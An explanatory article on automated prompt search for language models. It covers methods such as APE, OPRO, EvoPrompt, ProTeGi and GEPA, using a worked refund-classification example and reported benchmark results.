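# Automated search for prompts that steer language models

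## What it means to search for a prompt

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, which are billions of stored numbers, determine how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. Someone who wants different behaviour from a model can retrain it, which changes the weights, or change the prompt, which is the text it starts from. Changing the prompt is called prompt engineering, and at first people did it by hand, rewriting instructions and checking the output.

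Automated prompt search uses software to rewrite prompts. A proposer model writes candidate instructions, and the target model, whose behaviour the search is meant to change, answers a set of examples under each one. A program then scores the answers and keeps the candidate with the best score. The same model can be both proposer and target. No model's weights change during the search.

### The layers of a prompt

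The text that reaches a model usually has more than one author. Suppose a kitchenware shop uses a model to sort its mail. The input might open with "You work for a kitchenware shop. Be polite and never invent a price." The task instruction comes next: "Decide whether this message asks for a refund. Answer yes or no." The customer's message comes last: "The kettle arrived cracked. I want my money back."

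The opening text is a system prompt, which gives general instructions before a conversation and should apply to whatever tasks follow. The instruction about refunds is a task prompt, written for one job. The customer's message is the query, which changes every time. In *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning*, Choi, Baek and Hwang (2025) write the model's output as LLM(s, u, q), where s is the system prompt, u is the task prompt (which they call the user prompt) and q is the query. A search varies s or u and tests each version on a set of example queries.

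Other sources use "system prompt" more loosely than that paper does. Anthropic's apps start every conversation with a system prompt that supplies current information and encourages certain behaviours. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to that text do not apply to its API, the interface through which developers send text to a model and get text back. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, reserved "system" for messages from OpenAI and ranked application developers' instructions one level below, with end users' instructions lower still. *SePO* (2026) uses "system prompt" for a text tuned to a single task. The term therefore doesn't reliably indicate a prompt's scope, which matters because a prompt shared by many tasks has to work for all of them.

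### Why the wording matters

Searching for a prompt is worthwhile because a model can answer differently under different sensible phrasings. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a model which of four animals does not lay eggs. When they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template around the question, the model switched from the right option (dogs) to a wrong one (chickens).

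Changing the prompt can also have large effects over whole benchmarks. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews earlier measurements, including a gap of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy between prompt formats with the same meaning, and a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older open model from Meta.

Some of this sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 templates on seven models. For Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, on a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 0.28 when they scored the option with the highest probability. It was 0.005 when a judge model, a second model that rates outputs, compared the written reply with the correct answer. Human annotators then checked 300 questions from six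 benchmarks and found that on 73% of them, the replies were right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. That is considerably more stable than the older figures suggest, but the template still determined whether the reply was right on about a quarter of the questions, and on nearly half of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some of what a search gains may be only better-formatted answers, though format matters to the shop, whose software can only use a "yes" or a "no".

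It is less clear whether the problem shrinks as models grow. Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models and found lower sensitivity in larger ones, while one of the studies in Sadrieh's review found a slightly wider spread in accuracy for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat than for the 7-billion-parameter version. Both could be right, because Qin and colleagues measured changes inside the model and the other study measured its accuracy.

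One possible cause of prompt sensitivity is that two phrasings with the same meaning produce internal states that move further apart as they pass through the network. Liu and Chu (2026) measured this in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between the states grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. To a first approximation, that distance times the steepness of the model's response limits how much the next token's log probability can differ between the two phrasings. A high limit does not prove a large difference, but sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer. Their largest model had four billion parameters, so the explanation may not carry over to the biggest systems.

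*When Stability Fails* (2026) reports that when models picked 20 genes from the same data under two similar wordings, some models' two lists barely overlapped, even though each wording gave a very stable list on repeated runs. Rerunning one prompt therefore reveals little about how similar prompts will behave. In Sadrieh's own experiments on four models, the interaction between a phrasing and the particular example accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples, and a single template was rarely best or worst on every example. A rewording that fixes one answer may well spoil another. A new prompt therefore needs to be judged by its average over many queries, since trying it on a couple is close to useless.

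### The search as an optimisation problem

That average is the quantity a search tries to make as large as possible:

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in P} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(M(p, x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $p$ is a candidate prompt and $P$ is the set of all texts the search may consider. Each of the $n$ labelled examples consists of an input $x_i$ and the answer $y_i$ that counts as correct for it. $M(p, x_i)$ is the output of the target model $M$ given $p$ and $x_i$. The score function $f$ compares that output with $y_i$ and returns a number, for instance 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The "arg max" means that $p^{*}$ is the prompt in $P$ with the highest average score over the $n$ examples. Any layer the search does not change, such as a fixed system prompt, counts as part of $M$.

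*A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) write the objective in nearly these symbols, as an average over a validation set. Choi and colleagues write it as an expectation over the whole task, which includes queries nobody has collected yet. The shop cares about the expectation because it wants next month's mail sorted correctly, but it can only compute the average over the messages it has labelled.

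Two obstacles prevent solving the problem outright. The first is the size of $P$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ different texts of only 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try, which is why Ramnath and colleagues call the objective intractable.

Finding a prompt's score requires running the target model on the examples. Each run on one example, including scoring, is called a rollout, and it takes time and costs money. *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores four candidates per step on 50 examples and allows ten steps, which is 200 rollouts a step and up to 2,000 for a full search. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) treats a case with much poorer feedback, where the optimiser receives one number per prompt and no individual answers. This happens, for example, when a company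 tries a system prompt on live traffic and learns the user satisfaction rate some time later.

*Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) describes a search space with many separate local optima. It sampled 1,000 random prompts for each of two text-classification tasks and found this a very inefficient way to reach good ones. A search that built on earlier successes did better with a limited number of samples. Practical methods therefore look for a prompt that beats the ones they started with, without guaranteeing that it is the best possible.

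### One round of the loop

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*, break the usual procedure into four steps: start with one or more candidates, evaluate them, select among them and make new ones from the survivors, and stop after a set number of rounds or when the scores level off. The shop's refund task is small enough to follow by hand. (The messages, prompts and answers are invented.)

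The search starts from a seed prompt, A, which an employee wrote: "Does this message ask for a refund?" The proposer model adds two candidates.

- B: "Answer yes if the message contains the word refund. Otherwise answer no."
- C: "Answer yes if the writer wants their payment back, in whatever words. Otherwise answer no."

The target model now answers four labelled messages under each prompt, for twelve rollouts in all. The score function gives 1 if the output is exactly the right word and 0 otherwise.

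| Message | Correct | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle arrived cracked. I want my money back. | yes | "The customer wants a refund." (0) | no (0) | yes (1) |
| How long does a refund take? | no | yes (0) | yes (0) | no (1) |
| Please refund order 114. | yes | yes (1) | yes (1) | yes (1) |
| If the new lid does not fit, I will want my money back. | no | yes (0) | no (1) | yes (0) |
| Average score | | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

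The program keeps C. The model understood the message about the cracked kettle, but prompt A lost a point there because it didn't specify a one-word answer. B's crude rule happens to work on the last message, where C fails.

In the next round, the proposer model might be given C and the message about the lid, and write a version that says "wants their payment back now, without conditions". This version is scored like the other candidates, by running four more rollouts and comparing their average with 0.75. The rollouts are needed because the new wording may fix the result for the lid message but break the one for the kettle message.

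Four examples are far too few for real use, since a single answer moves the average by 0.25 and C leads B by exactly one answer. With the 50 examples that Liu and colleagues use, one answer moves the average by two percentage points, and their method accepts an edit only if it gains at least that much. Scores can also vary by chance because a model can answer the same input differently on different runs. Liu and colleagues avoid this by setting the target model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. *BT-APE* (2026), a method for classifying software requirements, takes the majority answer of three runs.

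### Three sets of examples

The shop should not expect C to sort 75% of its future mail correctly. C was chosen because it did well on these four messages, and some of that may be luck, a problem called selection bias. If the proposer model has also read the failures on the same messages, the next prompt may correct each of them without describing the task any better. This is called overfitting, and the gain shrinks or disappears on other examples.

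As a standard precaution, researchers divide the labelled examples into training, validation and test splits before the search begins. The training split is used to improve candidates, so the proposer model may see the messages in it and the target model's mistakes on them. The program compares candidates on the validation split. The test split is used only once, after the search, to measure how well the winning prompt performs.

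*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) follows this scheme closely. It ran its search with 100, 200 or 300 examples, divided equally between training and validation. In each iteration, the proposer model read failures from the training half and wrote revised prompts, which were kept or dropped based on their validation accuracy. After at most three iterations, the selected prompt was scored on a separate test set. *BT-APE* puts 30% of the examples in a pool for demonstrations and feedback, 30% in validation and 40% in the test split. The sizes of the validation and test splits are a compromise, because an example used in one can't be used in the other. A small validation split makes comparisons between rounds noisy, and a small test split makes the final figure noisy.

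Some methods don't keep three separate sets. Ramnath and colleagues' general algorithm uses a single validation set both to generate candidates and to choose among them, and Liu and colleagues likewise draw their failure cases from the validation examples. This requires fewer labels, which are often scarce, but it makes the validation score a weaker guide to future performance, so a fresh test set matters more.

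### Searching with and without gradients

Earlier researchers could improve a prompt more directly because they had access to the model's internals. A gradient measures how quickly the model's error changes as each number in a calculation changes. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights, but they can also be computed for the prompt. AutoPrompt, from 2020, used gradients to choose words. So does the later Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which, as Cui and colleagues describe it, computes the gradient of the error for each token in the prompt to find the tokens most worth replacing. A model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Prompt Tuning and Prefix-Tuning, both from 2021, put trainable vectors instead of words in front of the input and use gradients to adjust them while the weights stay fixed. The result is called a soft prompt, and it need not correspond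 to any readable text.

All of these need white-box access, meaning access to a model's parameters, gradients or token probabilities (Kleinkop et al., 2026, *PromptOps*). When a company sells its model through an API and keeps the weights private, customers can't compute gradients, and they can't insert vectors because the interface accepts text. Black-box search needs only the target model's outputs, so it works on these models too, and it yields a prompt in ordinary language that a person can check and edit. Its drawback is that a score such as 0.75 shows only how well a finished prompt did, whereas a gradient shows which change would help. Good candidates therefore have to come from another source. Automatic Prompt Engineer, a method from 2022, uses a language model to write them.

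## Proposing prompts from examples of the task

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) starts from finished examples of a task and works back to an instruction. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, gave a model a few inputs with their correct outputs and asked what instruction had produced them. This way nobody has to write a seed prompt. Or Honovich and colleagues had posed the same question earlier that year, under the name instruction induction, but they took one instruction from the model without testing it. APE collects many and tests them all:

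1. The program draws a handful of labelled examples (five in the main experiment) and puts them into a request to the proposer model.
2. The proposer answers that request many times, 50 by default, with enough randomness that the answers differ. Each answer is a candidate.
3. The target model tries every candidate on a random subset of the training examples, and the program scores the outputs.
4. Weak candidates drop out early, which saves rollouts. The program scores the survivors on the whole training set and returns the best one.

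The examples in the request narrow the search, because the proposer writes text that plausibly explains them. Zhou and colleagues describe this as approximate sampling from

$$\Pr\big(p \mid D,\; f(p)\ \text{is high}\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of examples shown and $f(p)$ is the score of prompt $p$. The approximation is loose, because the proposer has no access to the scores and can only guess which instructions would do well.

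### Forward and reverse generation

Suppose the kitchenware shop had no prompt, only its four labelled messages about refunds. In forward generation, the request describes a friend who received an instruction and some inputs, lists the messages with their answers, and ends with "The instruction was". The proposer's continuation is a candidate prompt.

One continuation might be "answer yes if the writer wants a refund now", and another might be "answer yes unless the message contains a question mark or the word if". Both fit all four messages, but a model following the second would also answer yes to "Thank you, the pan is lovely." A few examples usually fit more than one instruction, so it helps to have a varied pool of candidates and more labelled messages to test them on.

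Forward generation puts the instruction last because most language models write from left to right, but in ordinary documents instructions usually come before the work they describe. Reverse generation uses a model that can fill in gaps, such as Google's T5, so the instruction can come first. The template begins with "I instructed my friend to", followed by a gap and then the inputs and outputs. The gap can go anywhere, even inside a prompt that a person has already written. Zhou and colleagues did this when they searched for prompts that make answers more truthful.

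Newer models need less of this staging because they respond well to a direct request. In *Prompt-MII*, Xiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ask the model for a concise instruction to a data annotator. In one version, they ask that the instruction explain each label, give rules for unseen inputs and point out common pitfalls.

### What APE achieved in 2022

Zhou and colleagues ran APE on 24 small language tasks, such as making a noun plural, adding two numbers or naming the larger of two animals. The target was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. They repeated each search five times with different random seeds.

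The winning instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 tasks. Their interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, was 0.810, compared with 0.749 for the human instructions. The human instructions were reference descriptions that people had checked for correctness, which makes them a weaker baseline than prompts tuned to InstructGPT. The tasks were also easy to describe, and Xiao and colleagues point out that a single sentence could specify the simple ones almost perfectly.

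Zhou and colleagues ran a harder test on BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language model tasks. They filtered its 212 tasks down to 21 that a single clear instruction could cover, and used reverse generation to write the candidate prompts. APE's prompt beat the default human prompt on 13 tasks and tied it on four. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert, the average score rose from about 16 with the human prompts to 22 with APE's. Object counting accounted for a third of that increase, rising from 2 to 44. The score for detecting logical fallacies fell from 24 to 12.

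Their best-known result concerns a phrase. Kojima and colleagues had found that InstructGPT solved far more arithmetic problems if its answer began with "Let's think step by step." On MultiArith, a set of word problems, accuracy went from 17.7% to 78.7%, and on GSM8K, a set of harder school problems, from 10.4% to 40.7%. Zhou and colleagues looked for a better phrase in three stages:

- They had InstructGPT write out its reasoning on a set of questions, using the old phrase.
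- They threw away every solution with a wrong final answer.
- They searched for an opening, starting with "Let's", that made the remaining correct solutions as probable as possible.

The winning prompt began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and ended by giving the reason, which was to make sure the answer was right. With it, InstructGPT solved 82.0% of the MultiArith problems, up from 78.7%, and 43.0% of those in GSM8K, up from 40.7%. These gains are small compared with the 61 and 30 points that the human-written phrase had already added. The search also probably favoured prompts similar to that phrase, because it scored candidates by how well they fitted reasoning produced with it.

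### How much the pool contributes

Zhou and colleagues varied the number of candidate prompts from 4 to 128 on six tasks. The selected prompt's test accuracy kept rising with more candidates, but by less and less, and it reached the human level at 64.

Elementary probability predicts a curve of this shape. If a share $g$ of a proposer's instructions are good, and each is an independent draw, the chance that a pool of $N$ contains at least one good instruction is

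$$1 - (1-g)^N$$

With $g = 0.05$, that chance is 19% for 4 candidates, 96% for 64 and 99.9% for 128. Doubling the pool from 64 to 128 doubles the rollouts but raises the chance by only about 4 percentage points.

By the same arithmetic, a weak proposer can still produce a good prompt. Zhou and colleagues sampled 250 instructions from each of eight OpenAI models and scored them on 50 test examples. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions wrote better instructions on the whole. Every instruction from the largest InstructGPT worked reasonably well on the plural task, but half the instructions were off topic on a harder task, picking out the words in a sentence that start with a given letter. Small models wrote fewer good instructions, but testing was enough to find them. Large models were still the cheaper way to find a good prompt, despite their higher price per token.

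Further rounds added little. In the iterative version of APE, the proposer rewords the best candidates without changing their meaning. The average quality of the pool rose for about three rounds, but the top instruction tended to stay the same. The extra rounds helped only slightly on tasks where a single round had done worse than the human prompt, so Zhou and colleagues left them out of the default method.

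These results suggest that much of APE's advantage came from choosing from a varied pool. The comparison with Honovich and colleagues' untested instructions also supports this. APE added sampling and selection to their approach, and it beat their instructions on every task and with all eight proposers.

Testing matters because models are so sensitive to wording that it is hard to guess a prompt's score by reading it. In *promptolution*, Zehle, Heiß and colleagues (2025) give two similar GSM8K prompts that scored 37.6% and 53.8% with Llama-3.3-70B.

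Selection also favors prompts that score well because of mistakes in the score function. One of the 24 tasks was to write a word that rhymes with the input. Four of the top five instructions were to repeat the input word, and they scored almost perfectly because the score function counted a word as a rhyme for itself.

### One-shot sampling against iterative search

Most newer methods revise their candidates over several rounds, often after showing the proposer what went wrong. One-shot sampling, APE's approach of writing the whole pool at once, is still used partly to produce the first candidates for these methods. Zehle and colleagues' software library, for instance, can create an initial pool from a task description, an existing prompt or a sample of the data. Recent evidence is mixed on whether one-shot sampling is still competitive on its own.

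APE-style sampling does fairly well when the only feedback is one score per prompt. *Embedding by Elicitation* compared it with four methods that use the record of earlier prompts and scores. Each method could evaluate 30 prompts per task on ten tasks, with a Llama 70B model proposing prompts for an 8B target model. Averaged over its four opponents, APE-style sampling finished level or ahead 56% of the time. The figure was 58% for OPRO, which shows the proposer earlier prompts sorted by score, 40% for PromptBreeder, which mutates and recombines prompts, and 49% for TextGrad, which writes criticisms of them. The setting was unusually hard for TextGrad, which normally works from individual errors. The paper's own method, ReElicit, reached 81% by fitting a statistical model that predicts which kinds of prompt will score well. The record of scores was therefore useful, but just showing it to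 a language model gave little or no advantage over ignoring it.

*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) compares search strategies while keeping the proposer the same. Its one-shot version, Best-of-N, has the proposer write N edited versions of a seed prompt and keeps the best, whereas APE infers its candidates from examples. Its strongest iterative version keeps several good prompts between rounds and discards the best one only if another prompt beats it.

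On GPQA Diamond, averaged over six target models, Best-of-N with ten candidates reached 63.3% and the iterative search 64.6%. The validation set had only 40 questions, so this gap is well within the noise. Best-of-N used about 6% as many tokens, excluding those spent on scoring candidates, which make up most of the total. On SST-5, which asks for the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale, the iterative search led by 3.7 points. Keeping the best prompt found so far seems to have been important there, since iterative searches that always replaced the old prompts with new ones did worse than one-shot sampling from a proposer that had read a critique of the seed prompt.

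One-shot sampling did worse than a hand-written prompt when Acharya and colleagues searched for a scoring guide that would make a judge model's ratings agree with human ratings. The hand-written seed guide had a rank correlation of 0.555 with the human ratings (1 would mean identical rankings). The best Best-of-N setting averaged 0.546, and the iterative search averaged 0.674. Part of the problem is easy to fix, because Best-of-N discarded the seed before choosing a guide. Keeping the seed as a candidate would have ensured that the chosen guide scored at least as well as the seed on the validation examples. Matching the seed's score would still have left Best-of-N 0.12 behind the iterative search, because the prompt for this task needs many small adjustments and a fresh draft is unlikely to get them all right.

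*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) includes a comparison in which GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent frontier model, proposes the prompts. It was given ten of the target model's answers, each marked right or wrong, and wrote a prompt in a single attempt. The paper also used it as the proposer in GEPA, an iterative method that revises prompts based on failures. On PlanBench, where the target plans how to stack blocks, the single-attempt prompts averaged 0.435 and GEPA's selected prompt scored 0.508. On JustLogic, a set of deduction problems, the figures were 0.596 and 0.655. However, GEPA could select its prompt on a validation set, while the single-attempt figure is an average over ten prompts, so choosing the best of the ten might have closed some of the gap.

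With small models, iteration has shown less of an advantage. Xiao and colleagues tested APE and GEPA on 90 text-classification datasets, using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every label equal weight. With 50 labelled examples and Llama-3.1-8B, APE scored 0.278 and GEPA 0.296. With Qwen2.5-7B, APE scored 0.358 and GEPA 0.346. Xiao and colleagues also had the same models write a single instruction in reply to a more detailed request. That instruction, used without testing, beat both methods, and it still beat APE when APE used the same request. This fits poorly with the view that most of the improvement comes from selecting among candidate prompts. Xiao and colleagues suspect that small models can't reflect usefully on their own mistakes, which would explain GEPA's result better than APE's, since APE involves no such reflection.

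### Choosing the proposer model

A better proposer usually helps, and in some recent experiments it helps more than adding candidates. Acharya and colleagues tested proposers of different sizes on SST-5, with between 1 and 15 candidates. Accuracy rose from about 45% with the smallest proposers to about 55% with the largest, while the number of candidates made hardly any difference. The number of candidates had a much larger effect in Zhou and colleagues' 2022 experiments. One possible reason is that 15 edits of the same seed prompt resemble each other more than 15 independent guesses at an instruction do.

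The proposer's reasoning ability seems to matter as well as its size. *C-MOP* (2026), which describes an iterative method, kept a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the target and changed only the proposer. The target's accuracy on Liar, a fact-checking dataset, rose from 40.92% to 58.24% when it wrote its own prompts, and to 64.46% when a variant trained to reason at length wrote them. On BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-Bench, accuracy rose from 81.65% to 83.52% with the target's own prompts and to 86.24% with the reasoning variant's. A model can therefore be a useful proposer for itself.

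The strongest general model is not always the best proposer. Two studies of searches that change the software around a model as well as its prompt found no fixed ranking of proposers. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 was the best proposer on a tool-calling benchmark, but the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the largest average gain on simulated retail customer service. *MoMHa* (2026) reran its search in three domains with other proposers. Two open-weight models averaged 0.521 and 0.454 on a score that combines several aims, against 0.413 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three domains are too few to rank the models, but the results show that a search can succeed without a frontier proposer.

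Training a model to write prompts can make up for a large difference in size. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on more than 3,000 classification datasets, rewarding it when its instructions raised the score of a frozen copy of itself. On 90 held-out datasets, one pass with 50 examples scored 0.416, compared with 0.278 for APE. The trained model also wrote better instructions than a 405-billion-parameter Llama that had not been trained to write prompts. Its best score, 0.433, came from 20 examples. Putting 100 examples directly into the target model's prompt scored the same but used almost 13 times as many tokens.

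Singhal and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model in a similar way, using the target's marked answers. On Enigmata, a set of puzzles, the trained model's prompts averaged 0.516, compared with 0.448 for GPT-5.6 Sol's and 0.414 for Claude Opus 5's. On PlanBench, Claude Opus 5's prompts did better, scoring 0.581 to the trained model's 0.466. A separate version of the small model had been trained on each of these benchmarks. On JustLogic, which none of the versions had seen, their prompts scored between 0.530 and 0.544, behind GPT-5.6 Sol's at 0.596. Each training run required writing and testing 12,800 prompts, so it makes sense only for someone who expects to need many similar prompts.

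The request itself is easier to adjust. Xiao and colleagues tried two versions on their untrained models with 50 examples. Llama scored higher with the first version (0.354 versus 0.301), while Qwen scored higher with the second (0.387 versus 0.356).

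## Revising prompts from scores and errors

Automatic Prompt Engineer uses scores only to choose among candidates it already has. Later methods include the results of one round in the next round's request to the proposer model, so it can build on prompts that worked or fix those that failed. These methods differ mainly in what the request contains: earlier prompts with their scores, good prompts to alter and combine, or the target model's mistakes with a written criticism of them.

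### Earlier prompts and their scores

OPRO, short for Optimization by PROmpting, gives the proposer a record of the search so far. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, put three things into each request:

- the 20 best prompts so far, each with its accuracy on the training examples, in order from worst to best
- three examples of the task with their correct answers, marked to show where the new prompt will go
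- an instruction to write a prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible

The proposer answers this request eight times. The program scores the eight new prompts, adds them to the record and repeats the process. It runs for 200 steps by default.

The proposer never receives the target model's wrong answers, so it has to infer from the scores which wordings help. Yang and colleagues first tried this approach on numerical problems, where past scores can show which way to change a value. If the error had fallen as one value went from 7 to 6 to 5, GPT-4 was most likely to try 4 next. Wordings can't be ordered on a scale like this, so it is harder to tell why a prompt that scored 71 did better than one that scored 63.

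OPRO still found better prompts than people had written. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, Google's PaLM 2-L model scored 34.0% with no instruction, 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 80.2% with OPRO's "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Most of that gain came by the sixth step, when the search had found "Let's do the math!", with a training accuracy of 78.2%. The "Take a deep breath" prompt appeared at step 107.

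Yang and colleagues listed the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models, so the test set played some part in selecting the one that scored 80.2%. With 1,319 test questions, this is unlikely to explain a gap of eight points. A more important qualification is that this version of PaLM 2-L had not been trained to follow instructions. For text-bison, a Google model that had, the best prompt scored 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for "Let's think step by step".

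The gain has mostly disappeared on newer models. Liu and colleagues started OPRO from "Let's think step by step" on four sets of maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 79.49% with the seed prompt and 79.25% or 79.05% after the search, depending on the proposer. Llama-3.1-8B went from 69.91% to 69.88% or 70.61%. *MAGE* (2026) reports that with 30 training examples, OPRO scored the same as the seed prompt on GSM8K. Newer models usually reason step by step without being told to, so an opening phrase probably adds little.

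### Mutation and recombination

EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder, both from 2023, borrow their procedure from biological evolution. The program keeps a population of prompts and uses a language model, the proposer, to vary them. The proposer either alters one prompt (mutation) or combines two good prompts into one (crossover). The program scores the offspring and uses the better prompts as the next parents. Promptbreeder also evolves the instructions it gives the proposer for mutating prompts.

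Suppose one of the kitchenware shop's prompts has a rule to recognise refund requests "in whatever words" and another has a rule to answer no when a request depends on a later event. A crossover could combine both rules in one prompt. The proposer can write it without seeing any customer messages, because the scores have already determined which prompts became parents.

The effects of wording aren't additive, so combining two good prompts can produce a bad one. With PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%. Yang and colleagues also tried "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two meanings, and it scored 49.4%. An evolutionary search therefore has to test every new prompt, which takes many rollouts. This may be why Promptbreeder did poorly in *Embedding by Elicitation*, which allowed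 only 30 prompts per task.

### Written criticism of mistakes

ProTeGi, from 2023, gives the proposer the current prompt and some examples that the target model got wrong. The proposer writes a criticism of the prompt, then revises the prompt to address it. For example, the target model wrongly answered yes to "If the new lid does not fit, I will want my money back" when using the shop's prompt C. The criticism might be that the prompt has no rule for requests that depend on a later event. Under OPRO, the proposer would have received only C's score of 0.75.

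The ProTeGi paper calls the criticism a "textual gradient" because it gives a direction for changing the prompt. The comparison is loose, since the criticism is only a language model's guess at the cause of an error. TextGrad, from 2024, extends the idea to systems that call a model several times. The proposer criticises the final answer, then uses that criticism to criticise the earlier steps, much as training passes error signals backwards through a neural network.

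These methods have brought small gains on GSM8K. *GREATERPROMPT* (2025) lists ProTeGi at 51.0% on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, compared with 48.1% for a plain step-by-step prompt and 49.7% for Automatic Prompt Engineer. TextGrad raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 79.6% to 81.1%, or about 20 more right answers out of 1,319. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, ProTeGi raised Qwen2.5-7B's average by 0.6 or 1.5 points, depending on the proposer model, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 1.5 points with the smaller proposer and 2.2 with the larger one.

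### How GEPA works

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) combines written criticism with a population of prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems with several prompts, such as one that writes a search query and another that summarises what the search returned. It changes one of these prompts at a time:

1. The program picks a parent from its pool, which at first contains only the seed prompt.
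2. It runs the parent on a minibatch of three training examples and records the trace, which is everything the models wrote on the way to the answer, including their reasoning and any use of tools.
3. A feedback function returns a score for each example and, where possible, an explanation in words. This could be a compiler's error message, a list of the constraints that the answer broke, or the documents that a search failed to find.
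4. The proposer reads the prompt, the traces, the scores and the feedback, and writes a new prompt. The request tells it to include facts specific to the task and any general strategy that worked.
5. The program runs the new prompt on the same three examples and discards it unless the average score has gone up.
6. A prompt that passes joins the pool, and the program scores it on every validation example.

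When the rollouts run out, the program returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

The test on three examples mainly saves rollouts. A rewrite that fails uses six, three for the parent and three for the new prompt, while one that passes uses 306 with a validation set of 300 examples. The test is also easy to pass by luck. If the parent and the rewrite each had an independent 50% chance of answering any example correctly, the rewrite would still beat the parent 34% of the time. Telling good prompts from bad ones therefore depends mainly on the validation set.

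GEPA's most distinctive feature is how it chooses parents, the prompts it will revise. It draws them from a Pareto front, because always revising the prompt with the highest average score can leave the search stuck on one idea. To build the front, GEPA finds the highest score that any prompt has reached on each validation example and keeps the prompts that reach it on at least one example. It then removes any prompt that is dominated, meaning that another prompt does at least as well on every example and better on at least one.

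The shop's task shows the difference. Suppose the pool contains C and two other prompts (again invented):

- C: "Answer yes if the writer wants their payment back, in whatever words. Otherwise answer no."
- D: "Answer yes if the writer wants money back or asks about refunds. Otherwise answer no."
- E: "Answer yes if the message mentions a refund, unless the request depends on something that has not happened yet. Otherwise answer no."

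| Validation message | Correct | C | D | E | Best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle arrived cracked. I want my money back. | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | C, D |
| How long does a refund take? | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | C |
| Please refund order 114. | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | C, D, E |
| If the new lid does not fit, I will want my money back. | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | E |
| Average score | | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | |

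GEPA drops D because C does at least as well on every message and better on the question about how long a refund takes. It keeps E because only E gets the lid message right. A search that kept only the prompt with the highest average would drop E too. GEPA then draws the next parent at random, weighting each prompt by the number of examples on which it is among the best. C is among the best on three examples and E on two, so their chances are 60% and 40%.

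If the program draws E, and one of the three training messages asks for money back without using the word "refund", the proposer may add "in whatever words" to the rule about later events. The new prompt might then get all four messages right. A search from C could reach the same prompt, but only if the minibatch included a conditional request.

Keeping E also has a drawback. A prompt can by chance be the only one to get an example right, and with a few hundred validation examples, one prompt rarely does at least as well as another on all of them. Many mediocre prompts therefore remain possible parents. The weighting makes them less likely to be chosen, but the search still uses some rollouts to revise them.

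### GEPA's results

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and HoVer requires finding the articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether answers obey exact instructions about their form. In PUPA, a trusted model has to get help from an outside model without revealing the user's private details. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math contain maths problems.

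They compared GEPA with MIPROv2, which searches combinations of instructions and worked examples, and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores below are for Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Seed prompt | MIPROv2 | Reinforcement learning | GEPA | Rollouts for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
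| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 55.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 36.22 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 47.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 81.55 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 20.00 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 46.60 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 47.84 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

Reinforcement learning used 24,000 rollouts on every benchmark, about six times GEPA's average. The paper's figure of "up to 35x fewer" rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678. Most of GEPA's rollouts went to scoring prompts on the validation set. It needed between 79 and 737 rollouts on training examples to find its best prompt.

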